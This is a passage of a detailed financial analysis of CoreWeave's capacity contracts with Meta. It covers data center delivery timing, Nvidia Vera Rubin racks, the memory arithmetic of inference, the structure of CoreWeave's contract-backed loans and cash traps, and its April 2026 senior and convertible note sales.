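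The racks arrive largely assembled. Technicians connect them to power, coolant and the network, then run demanding test jobs to find faulty chips, leaks and bad cables. Finally, the customer does its own check. Global Data Center Hub (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that CoreWeave's backlog does not turn into revenue until the power is on, the racks are installed and the customer has accepted them.

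CoreWeave has to coordinate the timing of these steps. It pays interest on unused chips if they arrive before the building is ready, and rent on empty rooms if the building is ready first.

In November 2025, Michael Intrator said that the main shortage was of powered shells rather than power itself, according to the news site Parameter. By August 2026, he was describing a broader problem, saying in CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the growth of AI was straining the whole supply chain, from land and buildings to GPUs, networking and memory. CoreWeave had also begun passing higher component prices on to customers. Whether it can do that with Meta depends on the order forms. If they fix the price, CoreWeave has to absorb any increase in the cost of parts it had not yet bought.

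CoreWeave's results from the summer of 2026 suggest roughly how long the later steps take. Its active power, the power that is switched on, grew by about half in the second quarter, but its revenue grew by only 24%. More than 300 megawatts came online in June, too late to add much revenue that quarter. In the third quarter, active power grew by only about 13%, while revenue grew by 42%. Price increases explain part of that jump, but revenue also seems to lag active power by a month or more.

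### CoreWeave's record of delays

The best-documented delay is the one CoreWeave announced in November 2025, when an outside developer fell behind schedule. Parameter reported that the delay affected a single facility. Intrator expected "the overwhelming majority" of it to be over by the end of March 2026, so it probably lasted only months.

On the same day, CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, Gerut reported. One late building seems unlikely to explain a cut of $8–9 billion. Other deliveries may have slipped into 2026, or CoreWeave may have changed when it bought equipment.

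CoreWeave's total capacity has grown quickly since then. The table combines figures from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its annual report, its August 2026 call and Global Data Center Hub.

| End of | Active power (MW) | Contracted power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 590 | 2,900 |
| December 2025 | more than 850 | about 3,100 |
| June 2026 | 1,500 | 3,700 |
| September 2026 | more than 1,700 | more than 4,600 |

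In August 2026, CoreWeave was ahead of its plan and raised its year-end capacity target from more than 1,700 MW to more than 1,850 MW. Progress was slower in the third quarter, when it switched on only about 200 MW. In November, it left the target unchanged but raised its revenue and profit forecasts. Global Data Center Hub concluded that the better forecasts came from higher prices and a different mix of sales, not extra capacity.

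These totals are weak evidence of whether any one customer is getting its capacity on time. If CoreWeave opened one site two months early and another two months late, the total might look on schedule while the customer at the second site waited. CoreWeave doesn't publish a schedule for each site, so outsiders usually learn about a delay only when it is large enough to change a forecast.

CoreWeave is now building some data centers itself, including one in Pennsylvania, and in August it expected the first of them to open before the end of 2026. This gives it more control over the schedule, but it will have no developer to blame or seek compensation from if the work runs late.

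### The Vera Rubin rack

CoreWeave announced that part of Meta's new capacity will use Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300 systems in the September 2025 order. It combines the Rubin GPU with Vera, a central processor (CPU) that runs ordinary software and supplies the GPUs with data.

Nvidia puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Fast links inside the rack let the GPUs work together on a model too big for any one of them. CoreWeave therefore installs and tests whole racks, and a leak or a failed switch can affect many GPUs at once.

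The GB300 rack has the same layout, so the two are easy to compare. Most of these figures are Nvidia's published specifications, and those for Vera Rubin date from its launch in January 2026. The power figures are rough industry estimates.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and CPUs per rack | 72 and 36 | 72 and 36 |
| Memory per GPU | 288 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory speed per GPU | 8 terabytes a second | up to 22 terabytes a second |
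| Low-precision calculations per GPU | about 15 quadrillion a second | up to 50 quadrillion a second |
| Link speed per GPU inside the rack | 1.8 terabytes a second | 3.6 terabytes a second |
| Power per rack | about 130–140 kilowatts | about 190–230 kilowatts |

A Vera Rubin rack uses perhaps 50% more power than a GB300 rack, but its memory is 2.75 times as fast, so each megawatt can serve more users. That helps a company that has trouble finding enough buildings with power.

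At the launch, Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin could cut the cost of inference to as little as a tenth of what it was on Blackwell, the previous generation. I treat that as a best case. The machines in Meta's first order use the GB300, a later and faster version of Blackwell, so the gain over them is probably smaller. Nothing in the table improves by more than about 3.3 times, so the rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from better software, the faster links and a test that suits the new rack.

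CoreWeave had Vera Rubin running by December 2026. It told investors in August that it had been the first cloud provider to start up and validate an NVL72 rack, in the second quarter, and it brought systems of several racks online in the third. This was roughly on time, since Nvidia had planned for its partners to offer Vera Rubin from the second half of 2026. But several racks could mean only a few hundred GPUs, and CoreWeave hasn't said how many it has or whether Meta is using any of them. Other customers are also waiting, including the construction equipment maker Caterpillar, which has signed up for Vera Rubin capacity.

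### Why inference needs fast memory

Faster memory matters so much because a language model generates text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's internal numbers from memory.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each takes up half a byte, so the model fills 50 gigabytes. A GB300 GPU can read 50 gigabytes from memory in about 6 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at two calculations per parameter, takes about 0.01 milliseconds. With a single user, the GPU would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

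The usual solution is to serve many users together, since the GPU can read the model once and use it for all of them. But the GPU also stores data about each conversation so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. If that takes 2 gigabytes per conversation, the 238 gigabytes left over have room for 119 conversations. To write the next token in all of them, the GPU has to read its entire memory:

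GB300: 288 gigabytes ÷ 8,000 gigabytes a second = 36 milliseconds

Vera Rubin: 288 gigabytes ÷ 22,000 gigabytes a second = 13 milliseconds

The arithmetic for 119 tokens takes less than 2 milliseconds on the GB300, so memory speed is still the bottleneck. In this example, Vera Rubin would generate about 76 tokens a second for each user instead of 28. It couldn't hold more conversations at once, because its memory is no larger.

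Real systems often spread a model over many GPUs, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Arithmetic speed matters more when a user submits a long document, because the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the model from memory. A company serving both long documents and long answers needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory.

### Several sites instead of one

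CoreWeave plans to spread Meta's capacity over several locations. That would complicate a large training run, in which thousands of GPUs work on the same model and have to exchange results every few seconds. GPUs hundreds of miles apart can lose a lot of time waiting for each other's results. Companies can train across distant sites, but they need very fast connections or methods that exchange results less often.

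Inference is easier to divide among sites because one user's request usually doesn't depend on another's. Each site can keep its own copy of the model, and Meta can send a request to whichever site is nearest or least busy. The GPUs working on a single answer still have to be close together, but they may all fit in one rack.

CoreWeave says this arrangement makes the service more resilient, which is plausible for inference. If Meta had four equal sites and one lost power, the other three could take over all the work only if the four had been running at no more than 75% of capacity. At 95%, some users would have to wait or Meta would have to move work to its own data centers. To get the full benefit, Meta therefore has to leave some machines partly idle, and it pays for them anyway under a take-or-pay contract.

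Spreading the capacity across several sites also changes the risk of late delivery. Suppose each of four sites has a 20% chance of being late, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is late is 59%, compared with 20% for a single large site, but the chance that all four are late is 0.16%. Meta is therefore more likely to face some delay but much less likely to have all its capacity arrive late.

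However, a shortage of Vera Rubin racks or memory, or a fault in the new rack's design, could delay all the sites at once.

### Dalton, Georgia

The Dalton data center, which the $4.35 billion loan of December 2026 will help equip, is the only site known to be getting GPUs for a Meta contract. CoreWeave runs the site with Core Scientific, an Austin, Texas, company that started in bitcoin mining and now also hosts AI computers, 金融界 reported.

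CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion in 2025. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down because they thought it was too low, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). CoreWeave said afterward that the partnership remained strong. At Dalton, CoreWeave still depends on a company it doesn't control. A takeover would have put the building and the computers under one management.

No known filing or news report says that the Dalton chips are specifically for the April order. In *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*, the tech writer Hamza Faisal (2026) linked the loan to Meta's $14.2 billion commitment through 2031, which is the September 2025 order. But the article gave that figure as Meta's commitment to CoreWeave without mentioning the $21 billion deal, so the link may rest on an outdated total.

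The loan's six-year term, however, suggests that Dalton belongs to the April order. The loan runs to about December 2032. Lenders who rely on Meta's fees would presumably like those fees to last as long as the loan, and the new capacity announced in April is Meta's only known commitment that lasts that long. But CoreWeave will repay the loan gradually, so the lenders might accept a contract that ends a little early. On balance I think Dalton is more likely to belong to the April order, though it could serve both orders.

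Planned spending gives a rough guide to the size of the Dalton installation. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave said its next loan of this kind would cover more than 90% of the spending it was meant to fund, which would put total spending at no more than about $4.8 billion. CoreWeave as a whole planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 while adding about 1,000 MW of active power, or around $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, $4.8 billion would equip about 125 MW. Dalton could easily be larger, because the company-wide figure includes some buildings and some equipment for 2027.

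### How large the deal is in megawatts

The earlier estimate that Meta's $3.5 billion a year buys 140 to 175 MW assumes a price of $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, which Cape Fear Advisors attributes to CoreWeave's November 2026 earnings call. That price is secondhand and probably too high for a deal signed in March.

CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026, and Global Data Center Hub reported a further increase of about 10% later in the quarter, for a combined rise of about 37.5%. If prices for long contracts rose at the same rate as other prices, the comparable price in the spring was about $14.5 million to $18 million, and Meta's money would buy more capacity at that price.

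CoreWeave's actual revenue suggests an even lower price, about $9 million per megawatt per year. The company took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter, or $14.6 billion at an annual rate, from an average of about 1,600 MW of active power.

| Assumed price per megawatt a year | Basis | Capacity for $3.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20–25 million | Prices quoted in November 2026 | 140–175 MW |
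| $14.5–18 million | The same prices before the summer increases | about 190–240 MW |
| $9 million | CoreWeave's average revenue in the third quarter | about 380 MW |

The last estimate is probably too high. Some of the active power was not yet producing revenue, and the average includes older chips on older contracts. But short contracts pull the average up, because CoreWeave charges more than $40 million per megawatt for them.

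A range of 200 to 350 MW seems more reasonable than 140 to 175. The figure could be higher if Meta negotiated a large discount or fixed the price of its option in 2025. It could also be higher if the capacity comes online slowly, because Meta would then pay well over $3.5 billion a year once all of it was running.

The quoted prices and CoreWeave's totals may also be based on different measures of power, since a data center uses electricity for cooling and other equipment as well as for the racks. If the megawatts cover only the racks, and each rack uses 200 kilowatts, 200 MW would run 1,000 Vera Rubin racks with a total of 72,000 GPUs, and 350 MW would run 126,000 GPUs.

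A deal of 200 to 350 MW would equal about 12% to 21% of the power CoreWeave had switched on at the end of September 2026, and 4% to 8% of what it had under contract. CoreWeave had about 2,900 MW that was contracted but not yet active, so it probably doesn't need to find much new power for Meta, but it does need to finish the buildings and equip them. In the first nine months of 2026 it switched on about 95 MW a month. At that pace, Meta's capacity would take two to four months if no other customer needed any, but CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion by the end of September, mostly from other customers.

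## How CoreWeave borrows against Meta's contracts

CoreWeave has taken out at least two loans against Meta's contracts, $8.5 billion at the end of March 2026 and $4.35 billion in early December. Both are delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), and CoreWeave calls the March loan DDTL 4.0.

### From contract to cash

The borrower in DDTL 4.0 is an SPV named CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, which CoreWeave owns through other subsidiaries. CoreWeave assigns the customer's order to the SPV, as Meta's MSA allows, and the SPV owns the chips used to fulfill it.

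To house the chips, the SPV took over the lease on a 150 MW data center in Ellendale, North Dakota, and on two of the four halls in a 100 MW building on the same campus, according to the *Form 8-K/A* (2026) from Applied Digital, one of CoreWeave's landlords. If press reports are right that Meta is the customer behind DDTL 4.0, Meta's GPUs are probably going to Ellendale as well as Dalton.

The lenders agree to lend up to a fixed total and take a claim on nearly everything the SPV owns, as well as on the shares in the SPV. If the SPV defaults, the claim on the shares lets them sell the whole company with its contract and leases, which should bring in more than selling the racks separately.

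The SPV then draws the money in stages. TheEnergyMag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026), which goes through the DDTL 4.0 credit agreement, reported that the lenders cover 90% of the cost of equipment and installation, plus some fees. A cluster counts toward that cost only after the SPV certifies that testing is complete and the customer accepts the cluster in writing. If a data hall costs $1 billion to equip, the SPV can borrow $900 million and CoreWeave must supply the other $100 million. CoreWeave would also need cash or supplier credit to cover the weeks between paying for the racks and getting them accepted.

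Lenders were less careful with bitcoin miners in 2021. According to TheEnergyMag, they lent mainly against the mining machines, which lost both their income and their resale value when the price of bitcoin fell in 2022. A long contract with Meta protects the income from CoreWeave's machines as long as the company keeps them running, but their resale value can still fall.

Once a cluster is running, the customer's fees go into accounts set up under the loan agreement and are paid out in a fixed order. Power and other operating costs come first, then interest and repayments, then reserves. CoreWeave gets what remains. The lenders come after the electricity bill because Meta wouldn't pay for a cluster without power. A jump in electricity prices would leave less for the lenders, so the agreement also requires the SPV to stabilize its power costs, for example by hedging.

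### The terms of DDTL 4.0

CoreWeave announced that the SPV could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the full $8.5 billion as the equipment reached "stabilization", which presumably means running steadily. The SPV can draw money until June 2027 and must repay everything by March 31, 2032. It pays 0.5% a year on whatever it hasn't drawn, so $4 billion of unused credit would cost $20 million a year.

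Part of the loan has a floating interest rate of SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points, and the rest has a fixed rate of about 5.9%. Blackstone's credit business was the main investor, alongside banks, asset managers and insurers.

DDTL 4.0 is non-recourse, so if the SPV can't repay, the lenders can take its assets but can't demand the rest from CoreWeave. CoreWeave guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts", which *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* lists as fraud, deliberate damage to the project, misuse of the collateral, a voluntary bankruptcy filing and consent to an involuntary one. The list doesn't include late installation or poor service, although, according to the essay, CoreWeave had told investors in a presentation that the guarantee covered installation. CoreWeave guarantees its other DDTLs more broadly, though Cape Fear Advisors found that its guarantee for DDTL 3.0 covers only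 one of the two borrowers.

When the SPV took over the Ellendale leases, CoreWeave promised the landlord, Applied Digital, that it would pay the rent itself in certain situations. These include a downgrade of the loan to a redacted level, the end of the customer's contract, and the bankruptcy of CoreWeave or the SPV. So if Meta left, Applied Digital could demand rent from CoreWeave, even though the lenders couldn't demand that CoreWeave repay the loan.

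The loan's ratings, A3 from Moody's and A (low) from DBRS, are each the lowest in the agency's A range, three steps above the bottom of investment grade. DBRS used a debt service coverage ratio of 1.20, meaning the SPV has $1.20 left after operating costs for every $1.00 it owes in interest and repayments. It acknowledged weaknesses in the installation phase but considered the safeguards sufficient. It also concluded that downtime could rise beyond the level at which Meta starts deducting money before the SPV would have only just enough to pay its lenders.

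Installation problems may still expose lenders to losses despite the rule about accepted clusters, because Meta's right to end the MSA for a serious breach extends to every order under it. If CoreWeave finished four halls and failed badly on the fifth, Meta might be able to stop paying for the four that the lenders had already financed.

### How well Meta's fees cover the loan

The full loan is about 45% of the $19 billion that Bloomberg gave as the minimum value of the Meta contracts behind it:

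$8.5 billion ÷ $19 billion = 45%

To compare the yearly amounts, suppose the SPV borrows the full $8.5 billion at 6% and repays it over five years, with the same total payment each year. Suppose also that Meta pays its fees evenly over those five years.

Debt payments: about $2.0 billion a year

Meta's fees: $19 billion ÷ 5 = $3.8 billion a year

The fees are 1.9 times the debt payments, but the $1.8 billion difference has to cover rent, power, repairs and staff. At DBRS's ratio of 1.20, $2.4 billion a year would remain after operating costs, which implies costs of roughly $1.4 billion, or 37 cents per dollar of fees. CoreWeave as a whole spent 28 cents per dollar on running its data centers in 2025. DBRS may have allowed for higher costs or lower fees to be cautious, or the example's timing may be wrong.

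CoreWeave would be left with about $400 million a year. It would have put in roughly $900 million of its own money, the 10% that the lenders don't cover, and would recover that in a little over two years if nothing went wrong. It would then keep collecting the surplus and own the chips at the end.

The interest rate makes little difference to this calculation. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* put the overall cost in the mid-6% range, and at 6.5% the yearly payment rises by less than $30 million. The assumption of equal payments over five years also looks reasonable, because the loan in the example has an average life of 3.1 years, close to the 3.14 years that CoreWeave disclosed as the basis for the fixed rate. Average life is the average time until a dollar of principal is repaid.

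The timing of the fees matters much more. If the $19 billion arrived over six years instead of five, Meta would pay about $3.2 billion a year. After $1.4 billion of operating costs, the SPV would have about $1.8 billion left, less than the $2.0 billion it owed. The lenders know the real payment schedule and have presumably matched the loan to it.

### The cash trap

CoreWeave can lose its share of the money well before the SPV misses a payment. The SPV generally has to project a ratio of at least 1.20 before it can pay money out to CoreWeave, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. From mid-2027 at the latest, it also has to keep the actual ratio at 1.15 or higher. With debt payments of $2.0 billion a year, the thresholds would look like this:

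| Ratio | Cash after operating costs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 or more | $2.4 billion or more | The SPV can pay the surplus to CoreWeave if it meets the other conditions |
| 1.15 to 1.20 | $2.3–2.4 billion | The surplus stays in the SPV |
| 1.00 to 1.15 | $2.0–2.3 billion | The SPV can pay its lenders but breaks the loan's terms |
| Below 1.00 | Less than $2.0 billion | The SPV can't make its debt payments from current income |

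If DBRS's 1.20 was a forecast rather than a cautious minimum, CoreWeave has almost no room for error. In the example, losing 1% of Meta's fees would lower the ratio from 1.20 to about 1.18, which would stop the payouts.

A separate rule, the cash trap, applies even when the ratio is healthy. It keeps the surplus in the SPV if CoreWeave enters bankruptcy, or if either side commits a material breach of the MSA that lets the other terminate. In the example, CoreWeave would stop receiving about $33 million a month, while the SPV kept paying its lenders. The trapped money can help cover the SPV's later payments, so it isn't necessarily lost.

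The bankruptcy trigger keeps surplus cash from going to a failed parent company. The breach trigger is more controversial. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* argues that it takes effect as soon as a serious breach occurs, before the deadline for correcting it has passed. On this reading, a long outage could cut CoreWeave off from the cash even if it fixed the problem in time to keep Meta as a customer.

The wording may be less strict than that. The breach must give Meta the right to terminate under the MSA, and Meta gets that right only after CoreWeave's time to correct the breach has run out. A court could decide the trap doesn't apply until then. The essay's author is betting against CoreWeave's debt, and so has an interest in the stricter reading.

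The essay also says CoreWeave must put money into the SPV if the ratio falls below 1.15. Loans usually allow the owner to do this without requiring it, and a requirement would be hard to reconcile with non-recourse terms. CoreWeave might well choose to pay to protect its surplus and its relationship with Meta.

Lenders can also relax their terms, as they did with DDTL 3.0, which finances equipment for OpenAI. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), dated December 31, 2025, followed that autumn's construction delays. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* reported that the lenders postponed the first test of the coverage ratio until October 2027 and temporarily reduced the cash the borrower had to hold. The essay suggests that lenders would be less patient with DDTL 4.0 because CoreWeave doesn't fully guarantee it. But without that guarantee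 they depend more on Meta's fees, so they'd also have a strong reason to keep the contract in force.

### The December 2026 loan

In news reports, the size of the loan for Dalton ranges from $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion, mostly because the reports describe different stages of the sale.

| Stage | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First report, November 25 | About $4.5 billion | Yield of 7–7.5% |
| Launch, November 30 | $4.3 billion | Benchmark plus 3.25 points, at 98.5–99 cents on the dollar |
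| Final terms, early December | $4.35 billion | Benchmark plus 3 points, at 98.75 cents on the dollar |

The first row comes from a Bloomberg report, which Ehsan (2026) summarized in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* before the sale began. 中财网 reported the terms at launch in *CoreWeave借Meta芯片抵押获43亿低息贷款 避开垃圾评级高成本* (2026), and 金融界 reported the final terms.

At a price of 98.75 cents on the dollar, lenders hand over about $4.3 billion and CoreWeave's SPV has to repay $4.35 billion. The $54 million difference is in effect extra interest. If the average dollar is outstanding for three and a half years, this adds a little over a third of a percentage point a year to the interest rate.

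Demand for the loan was strong. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reported that orders had passed $8 billion and that CoreWeave had moved the deadline forward by five hours. Orders eventually exceeded $10 billion, more than twice the size of the loan. That total probably exaggerates how much investors wanted, because they often ask for more than they expect to get. The banks also lowered the interest rate by a quarter of a point and still sold the whole loan, which is better evidence of demand.

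### Why the second loan cost more

CoreWeave still paid a spread over the benchmark 0.75 percentage points higher than on the floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0. That adds about $33 million a year in interest on the full $4.35 billion, not including the discount. Both deals reportedly involved the same customer, and Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led both.

CoreWeave looked much riskier by late November, when its own bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18%. An SPV can keep its loans separate from CoreWeave's other debts, but it presumably still relies on CoreWeave's engineers and software. If CoreWeave collapsed, someone else would have to keep Meta's clusters running, and Meta might not wait long for a replacement.

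Lenders had also been charging more on CoreWeave's other loans. They charged 4.50 points over SOFR on DDTL 5.0 in May and 5.50 points on DDTL 5.5 in August, though CoreWeave reported the same Ba2 and BB+ ratings for the August loan. Part of the increase reflects the length of the newer loan. DDTL 5.5 lasts about five years but the contracts behind it average about three, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), so its lenders also take the risk that CoreWeave won't find new customers when those contracts end.

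How CoreWeave gets the money may be another reason. Ehsan said the December loan goes into an escrow account, from which CoreWeave takes cash as it buys hardware. Lenders who release money at purchase risk the GPUs never being installed or accepted. DDTL 4.0's lenders avoid much of that risk by waiting until the customer accepts the GPUs. CoreWeave had not published the new loan agreement by early December, so it may contain protections that the news reports left out.

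Borrowing also seems to have become more expensive for Meta. The five-year notes it sold in November pay 5.85%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is almost the same as the fixed rate CoreWeave got on DDTL 4.0 in March, when Meta could probably have borrowed for less. A general rise in interest rates would help explain the total cost of the December loan, but not its larger margin over the benchmark.

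CoreWeave's own condition is probably the main reason for that larger margin. The loan's investment-grade rating kept it far cheaper than CoreWeave's bonds, but didn't fully protect the company from the market's doubts about it.

### Does the loan stay off CoreWeave's balance sheet?

The December loan probably does appear on CoreWeave's balance sheet, although 金融界 reported that its structure keeps the debt off. Under US accounting rules, a parent company generally includes the debts of subsidiaries it controls in its consolidated accounts, even if it hasn't guaranteed them.

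CoreWeave's earlier loans follow this pattern. Its debt table for the end of 2025 includes about $9.7 billion of principal under DDTLs 1.0 to 3.0, based on *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. The SPV behind DDTL 4.0 is also a subsidiary. In its securities filing, CoreWeave disclosed that loan under a heading that covers both direct debts and off-balance-sheet arrangements, so the heading alone doesn't show how CoreWeave accounts for the loan.

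中财网 made the narrower claim that using a separate entity avoids adding debt to the parent company. That is reasonable if it means that the SPV is the borrower. The parent then has no direct duty to repay unless it guarantees the loan, but CoreWeave's investors should still see the loan in the group's total debt.

CoreWeave could keep a loan off its balance sheet if it didn't control the borrower. Meta has such an arrangement for a data center in Louisiana. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Meta guarantees part of the site's future value but doesn't consolidate the venture that owns it, because Meta decided that it lacks the power to direct the venture. Nothing in the reports on the December loan suggests that CoreWeave has given up control of its SPV. Ehsan also described the debt as CoreWeave's and Meta as only the customer.

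### Whose risk do the lenders take?

Friedman pointed out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that lenders charged twice as large a margin over SOFR on DDTL 5.0 as on DDTL 4.0, even though the collateral was similar and only DDTL 5.0 had a full guarantee from CoreWeave. The customers behind DDTL 5.0 had junk-level credit, and Moody's rated the loan five steps lower than DDTL 4.0.

Friedman concluded that the contract supports the rating and the GPUs mainly limit losses if the contract fails. Friedman acknowledged that part of the price gap may instead come from CoreWeave selling DDTL 5.0 to a broader set of investors, who may have wanted a higher return.

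But a customer's strong credit only helps lenders if the customer owes the money, and Meta owes fees only for capacity that CoreWeave delivers. Cape Fear Advisors described three ways to handle this. Meta could promise to pay whatever happens, even if the equipment fails, as SpaceX reportedly does on a GPU lease. Meta could guarantee the loan itself. Or the lenders could accept the risk that CoreWeave doesn't deliver and use the loan's terms to limit it.

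DDTL 4.0 follows the third approach, with tests, reserves and a cash trap. Moody's rated the loan below Meta, which is consistent with lenders taking some risk beyond Meta's ability to pay. The December loan probably works the same way, since no report mentions an unconditional promise or a guarantee from Meta. Its early price range was 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points above the rate on Meta's own notes, so lenders asked for little extra to take on the risks of CoreWeave's performance, the SPV's structure and the chips' resale value.

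If Meta broke the contract, it would owe the remaining fees, which should be enough to repay the loan. If CoreWeave broke it and Meta left, the SPV would lose those fees and the lenders would have to sell the machines or find another customer. The amount they needed to recover would depend on when Meta left. In the example with equal payments over five years, the equipment behind an $8.5 billion loan would have cost about $9.4 billion.

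| Years of repayment | Loan still outstanding | Share of the original equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.0 billion | 74% |
| 2 | $5.4 billion | 57% |
| 3 | $3.7 billion | 39% |
| 4 | $1.9 billion | 20% |

After two years, lenders would have to recover 57% of the original cost to avoid a loss. Used GPUs might sell for that much during a shortage, but some of the money went into installation, which has no resale value. Lenders are therefore most exposed in the first two or three years, which is also when CoreWeave is most likely to have trouble with new equipment.

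### Which Meta order backs which loan

CoreWeave redacted the customer's name in the DDTL 4.0 loan agreement, so the link to Meta depends on press reports. CoreWeave signed the agreement on March 30, 2026, one day before the order form for Meta's new capacity, and said the loan would help it deliver services that customers had "previously contracted". The loan therefore probably finances the September 2025 order rather than the new capacity.

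The loan may also cover the option in the September order. The order's main capacity ends on December 14, 2031, more than three months before the loan is due on March 31, 2032, while the option capacity ends on April 10, 2032, ten days after the due date. Including the option would also help explain why Bloomberg's $19 billion figure exceeds the value of the September order. But the loan's due date is also six years after the signing, so its closeness to the end of the option capacity could be a coincidence.

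The December loan more likely finances the April order, given its six-year term. If CoreWeave files a public copy of that loan agreement, it may redact Meta's name there too, although it left OpenAI's name in the cash trap clause of DDTL 3.0.

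## The bonds and convertible notes sold alongside the deal

On April 9, 2026, the day it announced Meta's new order, CoreWeave also began selling senior unsecured notes and convertible notes, neither of which gives investors a direct claim on Meta's fees. Senior unsecured notes are bonds backed only by a company's general promise to pay. Convertible notes are backed by the same promise, but holders may exchange them for shares on set terms. Fitch, Moody's and S&P all rate CoreWeave itself as junk, 金融界 reported, so its ordinary bonds cost it much more than a loan backed by a Meta contract.

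### Why CoreWeave borrows on its own credit

A contract loan usually covers most, but not all, of the cost of equipment for particular customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of the company's loan agreements and found that lenders finance 60% to 90% of equipment costs. CoreWeave gives a range of 70% to 100% of the related capital expenditure. At 70%, CoreWeave must cover $300 million of every $1 billion in equipment costs from other sources, three times as much as under DDTL 4.0.

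CoreWeave also needs cash for deposits on chips and, under DDTL 4.0, for equipment that the customer hasn't yet accepted. It has other costs that aren't tied to any one customer, such as head-office staff, interest on older bonds, and buildings it starts before it has a tenant.

These needs add up to more than the contract loans themselves. In the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's total debt rose by $25.9 billion after repayments, and only about $8.0 billion of the increase was in the SPVs. Senior and convertible notes supplied $14.5 billion of the rest, in these sales:

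| Sale in 2026 | Amount | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, senior notes (two sales) | $2.75 billion | 9.75% | October 2031 |
| April, convertible notes | $4.0 billion | 1.75% | October 2032 |
| June, senior notes in dollars | $1.25 billion | 9.625% | July 2032 |
| June, senior notes in euros | €2 billion | 8.5% | July 2032 |
| September, convertible notes | $4.2 billion | 2.875% | 2033 |

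The April sales made up nearly half of the total. Interest on all five comes to roughly $775 million a year, assuming a euro is worth about $1.15.

### The senior notes

CoreWeave set out to sell $1.25 billion of senior notes. Later the same day, it raised the amount to $1.75 billion and set the interest rate at 9.75% (CoreWeave, 2026). It sold the notes at par, so investors paid $1,000 for each $1,000 of debt. For that, they receive $97.50 a year until October 1, 2031, when CoreWeave has to repay the $1,000.

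About a week later, CoreWeave (2026) sold another $1 billion of the same notes at 102% of face value. The new buyers paid $1,020 for each $1,000 of face value, which lowered their yield to about 9.3%. CoreWeave received $20 million more than face value and now pays $268 million a year in interest on the full $2.75 billion.

The Meta announcement probably helped the sales, since buyers had just learned of $21 billion in additional contracted revenue. The same month, Jane Street, a trading firm, also committed about $6 billion to CoreWeave's cloud, and on April 15 it bought about $1.0 billion of new CoreWeave shares at $109 each. The follow-on sale came after both announcements, so its higher price can't be credited to the Meta deal alone.

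CoreWeave said it would use the proceeds of the senior notes for "general corporate purposes", which could include repaying other debt, and did not set the money aside for Meta's capacity.

### How the convertible works

CoreWeave planned a $3.0 billion convertible note offering and raised it to $3.5 billion on launch day. The banks handling the sale had an option to buy another $500 million and used all of it, bringing the total to $4 billion, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $4 billion convertible senior notes offering*. Latham & Watkins, which represented the banks, wrote in *Latham Advises on CoreWeave's Debt Offerings Totaling US$5.25 Billion* (2026) that it believed the convertible and the first senior notes were the largest such pair ever sold together, even before the extra $500 million.

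CoreWeave pays 1.75% interest on the convertible notes, or $70 million a year on $4 billion. At the senior notes' rate, it would pay $390 million. Investors accepted the low rate because they can convert each $1,000 note into 8.3612 shares, according to CoreWeave (2026). That works out to a conversion price of about $119.60 a share, 30% above the April 9 closing price of $92.00.

Holders can convert freely only from July 1, 2032, three months before the notes are due. Before then, they can convert only in specific circumstances. Their choice at the end depends on the share price:

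| Share price in 2032 | Value of 8.3612 shares | Better choice for the holder |
|---|---|---|
| $47.94 (the price on December 4, 2026) | $401 | Take the $1,000 repayment |
| $92.00 (the price on April 9, 2026) | $769 | Take the $1,000 repayment |
| $119.60 | $1,000 | Either |
| $150 | $1,254 | Convert |
| $230 | $1,923 | Convert |

CoreWeave can settle a conversion in shares, cash or a mix of the two. If every holder converted and CoreWeave paid entirely in shares, it would issue about 33.4 million new ones. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reported a third-quarter loss of $709 million, or $1.27 a share, which implies that CoreWeave had about 560 million shares. The new shares would therefore increase the share count by around 6%.

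CoreWeave may be able to force holders to decide earlier. From October 8, 2029, it can repay the notes at face value if its shares have stayed at or above 130% of the conversion price, about $155.50, for long enough. Holders would then convert, because each $1,000 note would convert into shares worth about $1,300.

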